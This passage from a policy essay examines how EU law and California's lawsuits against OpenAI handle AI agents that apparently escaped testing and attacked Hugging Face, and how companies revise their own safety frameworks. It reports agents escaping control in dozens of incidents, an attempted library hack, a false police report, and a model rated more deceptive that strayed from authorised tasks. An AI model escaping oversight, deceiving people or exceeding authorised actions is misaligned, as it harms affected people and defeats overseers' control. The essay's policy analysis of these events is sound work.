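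The remedies are also poorly suited to a model that was never on the market. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but these measures do little if the model was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warns that providers can also say they have shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators specify what they could require after an incident, such as restricting internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would suit the Hugging Face case much better than a recall. Legislators could remove the uncertainty by making the duties begin when a company starts a large training run, whether or not it plans to sell the result.

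The EU's Product Liability Directive may leave a similar gap. Gori notes that under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. An agent that escapes from a test seems to fit that description, even if the company could have prevented the escape. Gori thinks regulators may need to ask what the company did to prevent it.

### California's suit under general law

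California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 without having to settle whether the research model was a product. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two general laws in its caption, neither of them written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance protects rights that a community shares. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so the case could still involve a duty from an AI law.

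Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards that followed the attack (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

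Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Together, the two suits test whether a law that defines neither models nor agents can apply to both.

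General laws have worked quickly so far. The state announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued less than seven weeks later. These laws also won't go out of date when companies change how they build AI. But a developer can't learn from them in advance how strong its isolation must be. A judge would decide that after the harm, perhaps years later, for one company and one set of facts.

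The possible penalty is also uncertain. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The court orders Bonta wants may matter more than the money, since they could require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

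In part of its case, the state treats OpenAI's own statements as binding, arguing that the company promised strict control of its experiments and broke its internal policies. If that argument succeeds, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less. A company that had never described its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its tests were more dangerous.

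### What companies do with their own rules

A company's own standard can hold back a newer model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

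This is good evidence that an internal requirement can outlast one generation of models and affect a commercial decision. No regulator had to define an agent or prove a breach first. But OpenAI made the decision while California was investigating it and the EU had just gained the power to fine it, so we can't tell from this case what the company would have done without that pressure. An outsider also couldn't have forced the same decision if OpenAI had chosen to release the model.

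Companies have also loosened their commitments. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, among other conditions. Both changes are defensible because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. However, they weaken the commitments when competition is most intense, which is when people outside the company most need them.

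Some laws now make it harder for companies to ignore their own safety policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing them. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog, which serves a similar purpose. These rules let companies revise their policies quickly but make it harder to do so unnoticed. A company can still lower its standard if it gives a reason.

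Safety requirements also depend on someone checking whether they are met. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control. If that's right, OpenAI broke an old promise, which a changelog would not have revealed.

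METR's template shows how quickly a policy can be updated to include a new legal duty. METR based the August 2025 version on the Code. By mid-November, less than two months after California enacted SB 53, it had published a version that drew on both the Code and the new law and added a section on risks from a company's internal use of its models. A real company would need longer to carry out the new procedures, but revising the text need not take years.

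### Easy to update or hard to weaken

A statute is hard to weaken quietly but slow to fix, while a company can fix or gut its own policy in a week. One compromise is to split a requirement between statute and guidance. For the server agent, a statute could protect owners from commands they haven't agreed to and name the firms responsible. The AI Office could set the test and the permitted failure rate in guidance, and revise both when stronger models arrive.

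Legislators could also make it easier to tighten a requirement than to loosen it. A stricter limit might take effect at once, while a looser one would need a published explanation, an outside review and a 90-day wait. A company about to miss its own standard then couldn't loosen it the week before a release. But a regulator can't always tell whether a change is stricter. If the AI Office replaced the 99% refusal rule with a test of actual intrusions, some companies would find the new rule harder and others easier. A long wait would also keep a useless test in force. The slower procedure therefore suits limits on harm better than testing methods, and the law should let regulators replace a bad test quickly if the limit stays the same.

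Making promises hard to withdraw could discourage companies from making them. A legal minimum would reduce that problem because it would apply even if a company left it out of its policy. Companies could still promise more than the minimum, though they might hesitate if a court could later enforce everything they promised.

Regulators could collect the facts needed to choose between flexible and fixed rules. For each change to a company's policy, they would record whether it strengthened or weakened protection, and how soon afterwards the company released a model that would have failed the old version. If companies mostly tightened their rules after incidents and rarely loosened them before releases, flexible policies would deserve more trust. If most of the loosening came shortly before releases, legislators should put more of the limits in law.

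The most useful measure of how breaches are handled is the time from an incident to an order or a verified repair. It should be shorter than the time between generations of models, or the repair will apply to a system the company has already replaced. Nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, neither the EU nor California had obtained a binding order against OpenAI. Legal cases usually take longer than that, but OpenAI had already released a stronger model. Regulators would also need to record whether similar incidents became rarer afterwards, using independent monitoring so that companies couldn't improve their record by reporting fewer incidents.

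A few enforcement cases would answer some of the legal questions. If the Commission fined OpenAI for its internal testing and the Court of Justice upheld the fine, companies could no longer rely on the research exemption to cover dangerous experiments. If the court struck down the fine, legislators would know they had to amend the Act. Learning whether fines and orders prevent harm would take many more cases, including some in which regulators investigated a company and found that it had obeyed the rules.
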